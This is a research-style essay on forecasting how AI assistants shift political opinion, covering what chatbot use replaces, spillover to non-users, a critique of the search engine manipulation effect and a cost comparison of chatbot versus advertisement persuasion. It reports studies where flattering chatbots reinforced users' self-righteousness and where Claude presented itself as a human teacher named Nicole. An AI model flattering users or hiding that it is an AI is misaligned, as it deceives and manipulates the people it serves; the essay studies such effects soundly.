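Even an AI that faces no competing messages might leave opinion unchanged if it only replaces another source with the same influence. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Tappin argues that a chatbot has no single effect, because its effect is always the difference between using it and doing something else. A different alternative can therefore change the sign of the effect as well as its size. Similarly, a drug can work better than a placebo but worse than the treatment patients already receive.

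Tappin's main example is a *Science* study of sycophancy, in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right than people who used a less flattering one. In one experiment, researchers had told the less flattering AI to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified. That comparison measures the effect of flattery, but without AI, most people in a quarrel would complain to a friend or spouse, who may be even more willing to take their side. If so, a flattering chatbot could make people less self-righteous than they would have been without it.

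#### AI compared with a web search

Research on political knowledge gives the argument some support. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned Americans to look up crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, to use Google, or to have no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but about as much as Google users.

Luettgau and colleagues found the same with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) using either a chatbot or a search engine. Research widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot's advantage over search was only 0.02 points, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.13.

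More importantly for a forecast of opinion, the chatbot and web search moved people's political views in the same direction. Research increased agreement with progressive statements relative to conservative ones by 0.23 points, or about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the chatbot and search was again 0.02 (margin of error −0.12 to 0.16). If the experiment had compared the chatbot only with no research, the whole 4 points would have looked like an effect of AI. For someone who would otherwise have searched the web, the implied value of C is about 0.1, although given the margins of error it could be anywhere from below zero to about one half.

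In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and neither version changed beliefs more than the default. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects of persuasive chatbots in other studies. Participants were researching specific facts, so they may have had less use for the chatbot's opinions. People who ask an assistant to check a claim may be similarly hard to sway.

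The equality with search may not last, since the experiment used chatbots that mostly couldn't search the web. Search engines also now put AI summaries above their links, so someone who switches from Google to an assistant may already have been reading AI answers.

The comparison could also favour expert sources. According to Tappin, a 2026 review found that chatbots sometimes gave people more accurate beliefs about science than material from expert bodies did, and sometimes less accurate ones. In another study, fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT helped people less than fact-checks by human researchers. The same chatbots would probably have looked helpful if they had been compared with reading nothing.

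#### An assistant that replaces a more slanted source

Suppose 20% of adults start using an assistant that moves its users 3 points in a liberal direction, compared with reading nothing and after allowing for D and A. If N is the effect that the replaced source would have had, and E is the assistant's effect,

C = 1 − N / E

| What the users would otherwise have used | N | Difference the assistant makes per user | C | Population shift |
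|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the issue | 0 | +3 | 1 | +0.6 points |
| A search engine with the same lean | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A newspaper with a larger liberal lean | +5 | −2 | −0.67 | −0.4 points |
| A television channel with a conservative lean | −5 | +8 | 2.67 | +1.6 points |

A liberal assistant makes newspaper readers' opinions more conservative. An audit of the assistant's answers would show a liberal lean, and an experiment with a control group that receives no message would show a liberal effect, so a forecaster who relied on either would predict the wrong direction for these readers.

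Most populations contain a mix of these users. If half would have read nothing, 30% would have searched and 20% would have read the newspaper, the average difference is 1.1 points per user, the population shift is 0.22 points, and C is about 0.37.

The table also shows how one assistant could bring people closer together. The newspaper's readers and the channel's viewers would have moved 10 points apart, but if they all use the assistant instead, they move 3 points in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* notes that a chatbot gives one fluent answer where a search engine lists many sources, and mentions the worry that this could narrow people's perspectives. Switching to one assistant could reduce disagreement while making the whole population more dependent on one company's lean.

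N needs the same care as E. A newspaper that someone has read daily for ten years may have built up a large effect, and some of it will last for months after they cancel their subscription. Just after they switch, the assistant's effect adds to what remains of the newspaper's, so C becomes negative only later.

#### What campaigns would otherwise have sent

For a campaign chatbot, the alternative is whatever the campaign would have done with the same money. Tappin reports that chatbots clearly persuade better than no message and somewhat better than written text, but that the evidence on video advertisements is mixed. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's total effect was 20.3 pp, which was 6.8 pp more than the advertisement's. If the campaign could have shown every chatbot user the advertisement instead, C would be about 0.33.

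But many more people will watch a short advertisement than will discuss politics with a chatbot. Suppose a campaign can either hold a long chatbot conversation with 1% of voters or show the advertisement to 10%. If D is 0.5 for the conversation, the chatbot's immediate effect across all voters is 0.01 × 20.3 × 0.5, or about 0.10 pp. If D is 0.14 for the advertisement, the advertisement's immediate effect is 0.10 × 13.5 × 0.14, or about 0.19 pp. A campaign that moved all its advertising money into the chatbot would lose support, even though the chatbot persuades a larger share of the people it reaches.

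#### Finding out what AI replaces

Nobody has good figures on what political AI use replaces, and the best clues come from what people ask for. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages. Many of these messages dealt with public institutions and services, including requests for help with official paperwork. An assistant that helps someone fill out a benefits form probably replaces a government website or a relative's help, and either replacement may have almost no effect on political opinion.

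For people who do want political information, chatbots seem more likely to replace search engines and websites than television. Someone who watches the evening news out of habit may keep watching it after they start using a chatbot. When Luettgau and colleagues surveyed UK adults after the 2024 election, 54% had got political information from television in the previous four weeks, 33% from websites and 29% from search engines.

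Some AI use doesn't replace anything. Participants who used a chatbot finished their research 6–10% faster than those who used a search engine, and people may look up more when it takes less effort. If 60% of political questions to AI replace a search, with a C of 0.1, and the other 40% are questions people would not otherwise have looked into, with a C of 1, the average C is 0.46. A value of about 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for ordinary assistants, but the 60% is a guess, and anything from 0 to 1 is plausible. C can also fall outside that range if the replaced source leans strongly to one side.

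Tappin suggests several ways to improve on guesses, including diaries in which people record how they spend their time and experiments that pay people to stop using chatbots. Records of online activity show that people click through to websites less when an AI summary appears, but these records don't capture what people would have done offline. Widespread AI use can also change the alternatives. If most people ask an assistant their questions, a friend who used to follow local politics may stop.

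### Effects on people who never use AI

The identity assumes that people outside R are unaffected, but AI can influence them indirectly, and can even reach them directly without their choosing it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that users ask chatbots to settle public arguments online. Everyone who reads such an argument sees the chatbot's answer, including people who would tell a pollster they never use chatbots.

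Conversation can spread the effect further. If each user talks to n people who don't use AI and passes on a share s of their own change of opinion to each of them,

Total shift = direct shift × (1 + n × s)

Suppose the direct shift across the population is 0.4 points. If each user passes on a tenth of their change to each of three non-users, the total shift is 0.52 points.

The best evidence on s concerns voting. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters, some to encourage voting and others to talk about recycling. In homes that heard the voting message, the person who answered the door became more likely to vote, and the other person's likelihood of voting rose by about 60% as much. With an s of 0.6 and one such housemate per user, the 0.4 points would become 0.64.

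Larger multipliers are possible. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) estimated that an election-day message on Facebook in 2010 produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. But these studies measured turnout, and people can copy a friend's decision to vote more easily than they can adopt her reasons for opposing rent control.

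There is less evidence on how AI affects later conversations. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with another person, and those whose chatbot had disagreed with them changed their opinions most. This suggests that people can take a chatbot's arguments into a discussion with someone else, but it doesn't give a value for s, which depends on how much the other person's opinion changed because of the chatbot.

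Journalists and politicians could multiply the effect much more than ordinary users do. A reporter who relies on an assistant for the background to a housing story adds one person to R, but the assistant's framing may reach 100,000 readers. A party can have even more influence because supporters readily adopt their leaders' positions, as Gabriel Lenz found. Suppose a party's staff use an assistant to develop a housing policy, and the assistant's lean affects what they propose. If the party's supporters make up 30% of adults and move 4 points as a result, the population shifts by 1.2 points, three times the direct effect of 0.4.

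Such a large effect requires the assistant to have changed a decision that many other people also influence. Leaders are unlikely to respond to the direct effect, because most opinion polls can't reliably detect a shift of 0.4 points. They may also respond in the opposite direction, by attacking the assistant as biased or spending more on their own campaigns. The multiplier could therefore be below 1 as well as above it.

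Experiments that randomly assign individuals miss most of these effects and can even count them with the wrong sign. If people in the AI group pass arguments on to friends in the control group, opinions in both groups shift and the difference between them shrinks. Comparing whole towns, as in the research on Fox News, avoids much of this problem because most conversations between users and non-users take place within the same town.

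## The disputed claims about search rankings and votes

In 2015, well before chatbots were common, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his coauthor Ronald Robertson reported that changing the order of search results could change whom people said they would vote for, which they called the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). Epstein later told the US Senate that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. The experiments withstand criticism much better than the vote count does. Extrapolating from the experiments to a number of votes takes the same steps as forecasting the influence of AI assistants.

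### The 2015 experiments

*America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reprints the 2015 paper in full. The paper describes five experiments. Each of the first three used 102 people from the San Diego area, who read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. They rated both politicians and said whom they would vote for. Epstein and Robertson chose a foreign election so that participants would have no settled preference.

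Participants then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with five pages of six results. Everyone had the same 30 results, which linked to real web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. Everyone then rated the candidates and voted again.

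In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one result for the other candidate onto the first page. The share of participants who showed no sign of noticing the bias rose from 75% in the first experiment to 85% in the second and 100% in the third. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 Americans online.

The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet voted and showed each of them search results favouring Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These participants knew the candidates well, and no group saw neutral results.

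### Vote manipulation power

Epstein and Robertson report their results as "vote manipulation power", or VMP. If x people in the biased groups supported the candidate whom their results favoured before searching, and x′ did so afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

The table compares VMP with the same gain as a share of everyone in the biased groups. That share, in percentage points, is the proportion of people who changed their vote toward the bias minus the proportion who moved the other way.

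| Experiment | People in biased groups | Supporters before and after | VMP | Gain as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 pp |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 pp |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 pp |
| US online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 pp |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 pp |

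In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that VMP combines shifts toward both candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. In the first experiment, Gillard's support rose from 8 to 22 in the group of 34 that saw results favouring her, while Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in his group. The favoured candidates therefore gained 15 supporters on top of an initial 31, or 48%, and 14 of the 15 were in Gillard's group. The difference between the groups is partly due to chance in small samples, because the Gillard group began with unusually few Gillard supporters. Compared with the neutral group's final votes, the gains were 24 percentage points for Gillard and 12 for Abbott.

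Adding the groups together distorts VMP only slightly, because its denominator combines them too. The figures look large mainly because the denominator counts only the favoured candidate's original supporters. With two candidates, those are about half of the participants, so VMP is about twice the gain in percentage points, and with three it is about three times the gain. VMP can exceed 100% because it is a percentage increase, not a percentage of voters. In an example Zweig invented, each candidate's support rises from 200 to 420 in the group that favours them, an increase of 110%.

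For unfamiliar candidates, the best value of L from these experiments is 18.6 pp, from the American online sample. Gillard gained 16 pp and Abbott 21 pp compared with the neutral group, which supports this value. For well-known candidates in a live campaign, the best value is 3.6 pp, from the Indian study. Gandhi gained 4.1 pp there, Kejriwal 2.3 pp and Modi 4.2 pp, which is why Zweig puts the effect at 2–4%. A general drift towards one candidate during the study would distort these separate figures but largely cancel out in the average.

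Familiarity probably explains much of the difference between 18.6 and 3.6 pp. In the American sample, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the two Australians and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The Indian result falls between the effects of persuasive chatbots on stated votes in the United States and in Canada.

#### The formula for an election

Epstein and Robertson use VMP to estimate the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race:

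W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. In their example, 80% have access, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%, so W is 2%.

Zweig rightly rejects their description of VMP in this formula as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, but the formula correctly gives W as a margin, which is twice the number of people persuaded. Out of 1,000 voters, 80 are online and undecided. If 40 of them lean each way, a VMP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's supporters in this group from 40 to 50 and leaves the rival with 30. Ten people, an eighth of the group, have switched, which changes the margin by 20 votes, or 2% of 1,000.

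### Where 20% and 80% come from

The paper's abstract states that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". Zweig traces the 20% to India, where the measured VMP was 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson raised it to 19.8% by removing 56 people who had abandoned the favoured candidate after searching. Removing them increased the net gain from 77 to 133 and reduced the starting number of supporters from 728 to 672.

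The researchers justify removing such people by arguing that a search company could recognise them and would not show them biased results. But the researchers identified them from their final answers, which a company would not have in advance. Some would have changed their minds whatever they read. If the rankings had no effect, and by chance 50 people moved towards the favoured candidate while 50 moved away, removing the second 50 would leave an apparent VMP of 7%. A forecaster should use the 10.6% or, better, the 3.6 pp.

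The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, although Zweig places it in India. Epstein and Robertson's margin of error, 62.5% to 97.5%, implies that the favoured candidates had only about 20 supporters in this group at first and about 36 afterwards. Epstein and Robertson divided the sample in many overlapping ways, and among many small groups a few will show extreme results by chance. In India, VMP ranged from −11.8% among conservative women to 72.7% among unemployed men from Kerala. The margin of error for the latter group implies a rise from 11 supporters to 19.

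Even if the 80% were precise, it would mean an 80% increase in the number of supporters, which is about 40 percentage points if half the group supported the favoured candidate at the start. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), a later paper in Epstein's series, describes the original finding as a shift in the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. This treats a percentage increase in supporters as a percentage of voters, and one small subgroup's result as the top of a general range.

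### Replications

The effect itself has been replicated. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the online experiment with David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Among the 1,200 participants who received no warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the original 37.1%. Most participants were American, so most were again judging candidates who weren't on their own ballot.

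Another 1,200 people saw a banner naming the candidate the results favoured, and VMP fell to 22.1%. It fell to 13.8% in a third group, which also saw a label beside every result. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages, where the other candidate's material began. The shift disappeared only when results for the two candidates alternated. Because the experiment defined alternating results as neutral, this mostly confirms that the same 30 pages have no strong combined lean when ordered fairly.

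Researchers unconnected with Epstein have found similar effects on other subjects. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues cite experiments in which one-sided search results changed people's views on medical treatments and vaccination. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), from Epstein's own group, extends the finding to more topics.

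It is less clear that the order of results changes minds. In Epstein and Robertson's disguised lists, five of the six results on the first page favoured one candidate, so someone who read only that page would see mostly one side's arguments, whatever their order. To test the effect of order alone, Draws and colleagues gave 364 people with mild opinions ten results on a subject such as bottled water or zoos. Five results supported a claim and five opposed it, in orders ranging from well mixed to completely separated. Attitudes changed by about the same amount under every order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the pages they examined.

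This is weaker evidence against an ordering effect than it seems, because the main test measured how far people moved but not in which direction. Suppose that with mixed results half of the participants move one point up and half move one point down, while with separated results everyone moves one point up. The average distance is one point in both groups, so the test would miss a large effect. Participants also spread their clicks down the page more evenly than searchers usually do. Still, the explanation based on what people read is plausible. If it is right, L depends on how one-sided a person's reading is, and slightly one-sided rankings will have much less effect than the lists in the experiments.

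### From the formula to 2.6 million votes

The figure of 2.6 million is older than most of the evidence offered for it. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, quotes a March 2017 report from Epstein's institute. According to the report, in articles published from February 2016 onwards, Epstein extrapolated from the 2015 mathematics and predicted that bias on Google in Clinton's favour would shift at least 2.6 million votes to her over time. His team collected its search data between May and November 2016.

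The figure of 2.6 million matches the 2015 example, since it is two per cent of 130 million votes, roughly the turnout in the previous presidential election. If Epstein calculated it this way, it is a change in the margin, and only 1.3 million people would have switched their votes. The report treats it as a margin when it compares the figure with Clinton's popular-vote lead of 2.86 million and suggests that her lead might otherwise have been negligible.

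#### The monitoring panel

In *Taming Big Tech*, Epstein describes a system for recording what Google, Bing and Yahoo showed users before the 2016 election. The panel had 95 members in 24 states, 21 of whom called themselves undecided. The system saved the first page of results from 13,207 searches and the 98,044 web pages they linked to. Paid crowd workers rated how far each page favoured Clinton or Trump, and the researchers combined the ratings with the pages' positions in the results. They found that Google's results leaned towards Clinton on average in all ten positions, while Bing's and Yahoo's showed no significant lean.

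When Trump cited the work in 2019, Clinton replied that it rested on 21 undecided voters. Epstein answered that the number of searches was what counted, and that the odds of a chance result were below one in a thousand. He is right if the question is whether those 95 people saw results that the raters judged favourable to Clinton, which thousands of searches can establish fairly precisely. But a large number of searches doesn't make 95 people representative of the electorate, and searches by the same person are not independent evidence about the country.

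Statistical significance also doesn't show how strong the lean was. In the 2017 experiment, the biased lists scored about 2.8 on a measure based on page ratings from −5 to +5, where 0 is balanced. If the effect on voters is proportional to this score, real results that scored 0.5 would have less than a fifth of the experimental effect. A forecaster needs the 2016 results scored on the same scale before applying an L from the experiments.

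The undecided voters who matter most may have seen the least bias. The NZ Herald reported that the lean in Epstein's data was strongest for people who had already decided how to vote, and weakest in swing states. If so, multiplying a national average lean by the number of undecided voters would overestimate their exposure.

#### What counts as biased

Whether search results lean towards a candidate depends on what counts as neutral, and people disagree about that. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Google searches returned twice as many pro-Clinton articles as Yahoo searches. That shows a difference between the two search engines, but either could be closer to neutral.

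In a later project, Epstein tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters in three Californian congressional districts in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left*. Mainstream newspapers dominated Google's results, while Yahoo and Bing more often showed sites such as Breitbart. Epstein's model implied that Google's choice of sources had persuaded 35,455 people to vote Democratic. He argued that Breitbart's large readership entitled it to more prominence. Safiya Noble, who studies search engines at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to the idea that a search engine should balance professional newsrooms with propaganda sites.

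The two positions imply different counterfactuals. If the alternative to Google is a search engine that ranks sites by readership, Google's choices may have a real effect, but one that comes from preferring more reliable reporting. If it is another engine that also prefers established newspapers, there may be almost no effect. The scoring method also matters. Epstein, Hamidi and Baek (2026) explain in *A New Approach to Measuring the Political Bias of Websites* that they at first relied on Harvard ratings of 976 news sources while developing automated ratings. A rating of a whole outlet can label an even-handed article as biased because of where it appeared.

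Other researchers' audits of real search results help only a little. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) used a browser extension to collect what participants would have seen for political queries in the month after Trump's inauguration. It found significant differences in what the pages contained, which is a reason to collect results from many people's computers, but such differences don't by themselves show that either party gained. A Google executive has also cited a year-long assessment by The Economist that found no ideological bias in Google News in either direction. That assessment covered a news service in a different period, so it can't show what searchers saw in 2016.

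#### "Could have" and "did"

The 2017 report raised the question of whether biased results could have shifted votes. In July 2019, Epstein told a Senate subcommittee that he knew how many votes had shifted because his experiments measured precisely how opinions respond to biased results. He said the number was at least 2.6 million and could be as high as 10.4 million, depending on how aggressively Google had used several techniques. Trump then tweeted that Google had "manipulated" between 2.6 and 16 million votes. Epstein corrected the upper figure and told The Daily Signal, "I have never claimed that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election".

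In his 2023 testimony, he said that Google alone "shifted more than 2.6 million votes" using subliminal techniques. No new measurement of votes supports the change from "could have" to "shifted". The experiments show that a strongly biased list can change preferences, and the panel suggests that real lists were somewhat biased, but neither measured how people voted in the 2016 election.

### Google's reply and the statisticians' objection

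Google told The Daily Signal that it had "never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in December 2018 that the company had investigated Epstein's findings and considered the method flawed. Google's denial is about intention, which an estimate of votes doesn't depend on. Epstein and Robertson wrote in 2015 that an algorithm could favour a candidate without anyone at the company intending it. Google could answer the larger question of whether its rankings shifted votes by releasing data on what undecided voters searched for and saw, which nobody else can measure on the same scale.

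The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung focused on the experiments in *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (The Daily Beast, 2015). They first suspected that the researchers had picked a few lucky results out of noisy data, but all 60 comparisons they counted went in the predicted direction, and they accepted that the effect was strong and consistent. They objected to using it as a forecast. Participants gave their opinion before and after being told to search, so they could reasonably assume that they were supposed to respond to what they had read. They also saw only one source, and had to reach the fourth or fifth page of results to find anything strongly in favour of the candidate the rankings did not favour.

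Demand effects of the size other researchers have measured are too small to explain most of the 18.6 pp, but they could account for a good part of the 3.6 pp in India. The use of extreme lists is the stronger objection to the claim about 2016, because it applies even if every participant answered honestly.

Replying to critics, Epstein told The Daily Signal that he had presented his method at two scientific conferences before publishing the 2016 findings, and that the monitoring project was a system for preserving evidence, not an experiment. This is a fair defence of the project, but it also means that the project can't measure an effect on votes. He also argues that a campaign can answer a rival's advertisement but not a search ranking. This is partly right, because a campaign can't put its own pages at the top of Google's results, though it can still reach the same voters through other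 media.

His most important argument concerns repetition. The 2015 paper concedes that the effect of one search may be temporary, then speculates that hundreds or thousands of exposures would make it stable and stronger. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports increasingly large shifts after several exposures to similarly biased content. This is useful evidence on whether the effect builds up, but forecasting an election also requires knowing how much of it lasts between searches days or weeks apart, and how many searches an undecided voter makes about the candidates.

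By December 2023 he had also enlarged his monitoring panel to more than 13,000 registered voters in all 50 states. He testified that Google once stopped favouring one side on the day three senators wrote to its chief executive about his data. If Google did stop on a known date, polls of undecided Google users before and after it would test the effect on votes much better than another extrapolation.

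### The claim in terms of the five factors

In the identity's terms, R is 8% in the 2015 example, because 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided. L is 12.5 pp, half of the 25% VMP, and D, A and C are all 1. The population shift is therefore 1 pp. Among 130 million voters, that means 1.3 million switch their votes and the margin changes by 2.6 million. The next table changes these assumptions cumulatively.

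| Assumption | Votes that switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 example | 1,300,000 | 2,600,000 |
| L is 3.6 pp, as in India | 370,000 | 750,000 |
| Only half of the undecided voters search for the candidates, so R is 4% | 190,000 | 370,000 |
| D is 0.5 | 90,000 | 190,000 |
| A is 0.6, for one search at some time in the past month | 60,000 | 110,000 |
| A is 4 instead, because repeated searches build up | 370,000 | 750,000 |

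The halving of R is a guess. Ramesh Srinivasan, an information scientist quoted by the Los Angeles Times, questions how many undecided voters use Google to decide. The values of D and A come from other kinds of persuasion. C stays at 1 because L is based on a comparison of differently ordered lists, which already subtracts much of the effect a balanced search engine would have had.

All six rows assume search results as one-sided as those in the experiments, so the real figures for 2016 should be lower if Google's results leaned only slightly. On the other hand, R could be too small. Epstein and Robertson recruited their Indian participants as undecided voters, but Zweig doubts that they were undecided, since they knew the candidates well and all named one. If they were ordinary voters, the 3.6 pp applies to everyone who searches. If that group is 30% of the electorate, D is 0.5 and A is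 0.6, about 420,000 votes would switch, seven times as many as with the narrower definition of R. Doubt about whether the participants were undecided is therefore a reason for a larger forecast as well as a smaller one.

Zweig acknowledges that even the lower figures could decide a very close race. The paper mentions Florida in 2000, where the margin in the presidential race was 537 votes. This example illustrates what a small effect could do in an unusually close election, but it is not evidence that search rankings changed the result of a particular one.

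### What carries over to AI assistants

The case suggests that a forecast of assistants' influence should not combine an experiment that exaggerates a lean with an audit that finds some lean in the ordinary product. The experiment has to use the answers that people really get. This is easier with an assistant than with a search engine, because researchers can give participants the default version, as several teams have done.

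Epstein's monitoring method is also worth copying. He saw early that nobody outside the company can reconstruct users' search results after they vanish, and that studying personalised results requires data from many people's computers. The problem is worse with assistants, because their wording can change every time and depends on the earlier conversation. A large panel of volunteers who share their political conversations would let a forecaster measure reach, dose and lean in the same people. Researchers would still need a randomised experiment to measure the effect on opinion.

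The numbers from the SEME experiments are a poor guide to the influence of AI assistants. A ranking changes which existing pages people open, and everyone in those experiments could scroll down to the other candidate's material. An assistant writes a single answer and selects what goes into it. If people adopt the majority view among what they read, a one-sided answer could have more influence than a biased list, because there are no other results below it. But an answer can also present both sides in one paragraph, much as the alternating list did, and this may give a more balanced picture than a searcher gets from opening two or three links.

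*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested an intermediate case by comparing biased search pages with and without an answer box. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People clicked on 3.35 results with the box, compared with 4.25 without it. This suggests that an answer partly replaces reading, but because the results below the box were also biased, the experiment can't show what effect the answer would have alone.

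Trust may carry over more directly from search to assistants. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* attributes the size of SEME to habit. Most searches are for simple facts and the correct answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to rely on the top result even when a question has no correct answer. Someone who uses an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets could develop the same habit, though the evidence that trust in an assistant grows with use is mixed.

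Unlike a ranked list of search results, an assistant can hold a dialogue. It can answer a user's particular objection, which may be why conversation persuaded people more than a written message in the large British experiments. The user can also ask for the other side's best argument and get it in seconds, without finding the page where it appears. How often people do this is unknown, but researchers could easily count it if a panel of users shared their conversations.

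## Building an estimate step by step

Like Epstein, Chen and colleagues published a calculation that goes from a survey experiment to a number of votes. In their study of Claude's effect on support for in-state tuition, they also estimated what a campaign would pay to persuade one voter with a chatbot or with an advertisement, and concluded that chatbots might be cheaper. They published nearly all of their inputs, so anyone can change one at a time and see which ones the conclusion depends on.

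### The cost of persuading one voter

The comparison starts from the finding that chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, the three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect as Claude, both at first and five weeks later. Claude introduced itself as a teacher called Nicole to about half of the people who chatted with it, and hiding the AI this way made no detectable difference.

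Three minutes is long for a campaign advertisement, so Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants, a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three issues. The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the message's side, compared with people who watched an unrelated video.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Advertisement |
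|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for immigrants without legal status | 20.3 pp | 19.1 pp |
| Transgender people using the restroom of the gender they live as | 6.0 pp | 9.8 pp |
| No rise in the minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 pp | 9.7 pp |

Across the three issues combined, chatbots and advertisements differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Chen and colleagues then took 5 pp, roughly what remained of the tuition effect after five weeks, as the lasting effect of both methods. The cost per persuaded voter follows from

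cost of one exposure / (lasting effect × deflator)

where a "persuaded voter" is someone who supports the tuition proposal because of the message.

Campaign practitioners put the price of advertisements at about $50 per thousand viewings, or 5 cents each. To get a deflator, Chen and colleagues invited 17 academics and practitioners to predict how a survey result would carry over to a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip, and 12 replied. The researchers described a video with an immediate effect of 16 pp and asked what percentage of that effect would remain in a real campaign one day after viewing. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, citing the near-zero effects in field experiments and evidence that experts overestimate persuasion. The cost is then 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01), or $100.

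For chatbots, the cost depends on finding people willing to talk. The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat. These reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. A later advertisement offered a $1 gift card. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 typed at least one message and 73 typed at least two. Most people who opened the chat typed nothing. The third option was to pay people on Prolific, at about $2.39 a conversation.

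The last column of the table below replaces the researchers' deflators with the experts' median for advertisements and with 0.5 for conversations, the middle value suggested earlier for conversations that users start.

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Deflator used | Cost per persuaded voter | Cost with deflators of 14% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 | $7 |
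| Chatbot, unpaid Meta recruits | $3.68 | 100% | $74 | $147 |
| Chatbot, Meta recruits offered $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 | $106 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 | $96 |

These figures are from the 2025 preprint. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026 has a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots and the same $100 for traditional methods. The first experiment also has 5,150 people in the published version, 48 fewer than in the preprint.

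### How the deflator decides the ranking

Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to a hundredth but did not reduce the chatbot's. With their inputs of 5 cents and 5 pp, persuading one person by advertisement costs $1 divided by the advertisement's deflator. At the experts' median deflator, that is about $7. Advertisements are then cheaper than every kind of chatbot recruitment, even if conversations lose none of their effect outside the survey.

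Chatbots are cheaper than advertisements per persuaded voter only if advertisements keep less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of their survey effect, depending on how the campaign recruits. The price of advertising matters as much as this deflator. YouTube advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand viewings, according to data from Google, and at those prices a persuaded voter costs $5 to $16 even with a deflator of 1%. Chatbots are therefore cheaper only under both the lowest expert answer for the deflator and the higher of the two price estimates for advertising.

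The researchers acknowledged that they might be overstating the chatbot's effect, partly because they credited the full 5 pp to anyone who typed even one message, while the median participant in the first experiment took four turns. Counting only people who typed at least two messages raises the cost of the $1 recruits from $53 to about $73.

The 14% has problems too. It comes from 12 experts, whose answers differ by a factor of 60. They were predicting the effect a day after viewing, so their answers already allow for a little fading. They were also predicting only the effect of an advertisement, so their 14% can't serve as a chatbot's deflator. The 5 pp is also uncertain, because it comes from the three-minute video and nobody measured how much of a 30-second advertisement's effect lasts. If the lasting effect of a short advertisement were only 1 pp, the cost at the median deflator would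 be about $36, still below the cheapest chatbot.

In a later test of seven newer models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video on the tuition issue. If that advantage lasted for five weeks, the chatbot costs in the last column would fall to between $64 and $98, still far more than the $7 for advertisements.

Advertisements also reach more people than conversations do. In the $1 trial, 0.9% of those who saw the invitation typed two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters, or half as many with a deflator of 50%. The 57,000 may be too high even before this discount, because a university placed the advertisements for the trial, and people respond more readily to universities than to other organisations. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42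 million people and persuade 21,000 of them with a deflator of 1%, or 294,000 with a deflator of 14%.

### Two cases for AI assistants

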